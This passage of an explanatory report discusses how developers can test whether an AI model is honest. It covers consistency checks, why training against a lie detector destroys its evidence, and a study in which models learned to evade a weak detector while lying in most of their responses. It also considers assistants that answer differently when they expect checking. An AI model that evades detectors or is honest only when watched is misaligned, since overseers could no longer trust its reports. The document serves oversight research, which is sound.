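*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) examines whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. It measures inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The measure also allows for prices that change as the trader bets.

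The researchers compared this measure of inconsistency with forecasting error on questions with known outcomes. One rule requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. On one set of questions, inconsistency on this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the negation rule on another set, the correlation was −0.36, so the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate. Average inconsistency over all ten rules had a correlation with error of 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and on how inconsistency was measured. Part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

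Removing the contradictions didn't reliably make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that queried a model with several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. Its answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules but fails the rule about P and Q, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason some rules are more informative than others.

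If two claims contradict each other, the engineers have good reason to investigate both. A coherent report is only weak evidence of honesty, and weaker still if the developer trained the assistant to be coherent.

### A lie detector kept out of training

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, uses invented numbers to explain why the use of a test in training matters so much. His example is about whether a model has the goals its developers intended, but the same calculation works for honesty. Suppose that only 10% of the assistants a developer might produce are honest, and that a lie detector passes 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the dishonest ones. Of 1,000 assistants, 90 of the 100 honest ones would pass, as would 90 of the 900 dishonest ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an assistant that passes is honest:

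$$\Pr(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=0.5$$

The pass raises the developer's confidence from 10% to 50%. Writing the rule in terms of odds shows where the increase comes from:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{honest})}{\Pr(\text{dishonest})}=9\times\frac19=1$$

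The ratio of 9 measures the strength of the evidence. A second, equally good detector with independent errors would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the developer's confidence to 90%. Two detectors built on the same kinds of lies would probably share many errors, so a second pass would add less.

These error rates must also hold for the lies the developer is worried about, and lie detectors often do worse on unfamiliar lies. Suppose all the dishonest assistants lie only about uncheckable claims, and this detector passes 40% of them. A pass would then raise the developer's confidence from 10% to just 20%. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes the similar point that pass rates mean little unless people know how many failures a test catches. Suppose a detector passes 97% of an assistant's claims and never raises a false alarm, so the other 3% are all lies. The share of claims that are lies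 would be 5% if the detector catches 60% of lies, but about 3% if it catches 99%.

Now suppose the developer penalises the assistant during training whenever the detector flags it. If, as MacDermott assumes, a small change is enough to get a dishonest model past the test, training will probably produce that change, and almost every dishonest model will pass. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1, so a pass leaves the developer's confidence at 10%.

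He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. If Alice stops strangers in the street, the first one who can translate it probably speaks French. If Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and offers £1,000,000 for a translation, someone who speaks no French can look it up before coming to see him.

MacDermott would therefore run the detector only at the end of training, discard any model that fails and train another by a different method. With his numbers, 18% of models pass, so the developer would need to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that a company might not be willing to discard several expensive models. Each failure should also make the developer less confident in its remaining methods, because the same people probably developed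 them from similar ideas.

The reply also argues that training on a test can be worthwhile if it makes more models honest in the first place. The outcome depends on whether the gain in honesty outweighs the loss of evidence, as these invented cases show:

| Use of the detector | Honest before the test | Honest models that pass | Dishonest models that pass | Chance of honesty after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
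| Kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Used in training; models learn only to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Used in training; some models become honest | 30% | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Used in training; most models become honest | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the detector provides no evidence, yet the developer has the best chance of an honest model. However, the developer can't tell from the passes which of the last three rows describes its own training.

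*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that models could learn either honesty or evasion when training rewarded lies that a detector missed. With one reinforcement-learning method, models mostly became honest when the detector caught nearly all lies. When it caught fewer than about 70%, they lied in most of their responses and avoided detection. The study used one dataset and small models, so the threshold may differ elsewhere. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector out of training to check whether a model has learned to evade the first. If the assistant passed the first detector but failed the second, its developer would have good reason to suspect evasion.

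### Choosing checks that resemble the unchecked claims

The cheapest claims to check are usually easy, familiar and free of pressure, unlike many of the claims that matter. The engineers could spend part of their budget on more expensive checks, such as hiring a chemist to work through the hardest chapter of the derivation or a lawyer to read every patent in one small field. They could also look for checkable facts that the client would prefer not to hear, such as the fires in the 2019 trial. A few checks should cover claims that are difficult, unfamiliar and made under pressure.

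How the engineers choose claims within a category also matters. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact from a case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily changed it in half the cases where the model had predicted no violation. The engineers could similarly look for the claims the recommendation depends on most and vary the wording of their questions about them.

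They should then report the results by how far the checked claims are from the assistant's honesty training. Suppose the developer trained the assistant on easy questions about published papers, without any pressure to lie, and the engineers later check 100 new claims from several reports:

| How the claims differ from the training examples | Honest claims |
|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 79 of 80 (99%) |
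| Harder, on a new subject, or under pressure | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Two or more of these differences | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All claims together | 93 of 100 (93%) |

The 93% average is high mostly because the engineers checked many easy claims. If most of the unchecked claims differ from the training examples in two or more ways, the 40% rate is more relevant, but it comes from only five checks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The engineers would learn more by moving some of their next checks from the first row to the third.

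A table without such a decline would be more reassuring, but the assistant could still treat claims differently depending on whether it expects anyone to check them. To test this, the engineers need claims that only *look* uncheckable. For example, the manufacturer might have run cells with an older electrolyte for ten years and never published the measurements. If the assistant hasn't seen those measurements, the engineers could ask it to predict how much capacity such cells lose in a decade and how confident it is. They could then compare several such predictions with the measurements, and with what the assistant says when nothing depends on the answer.
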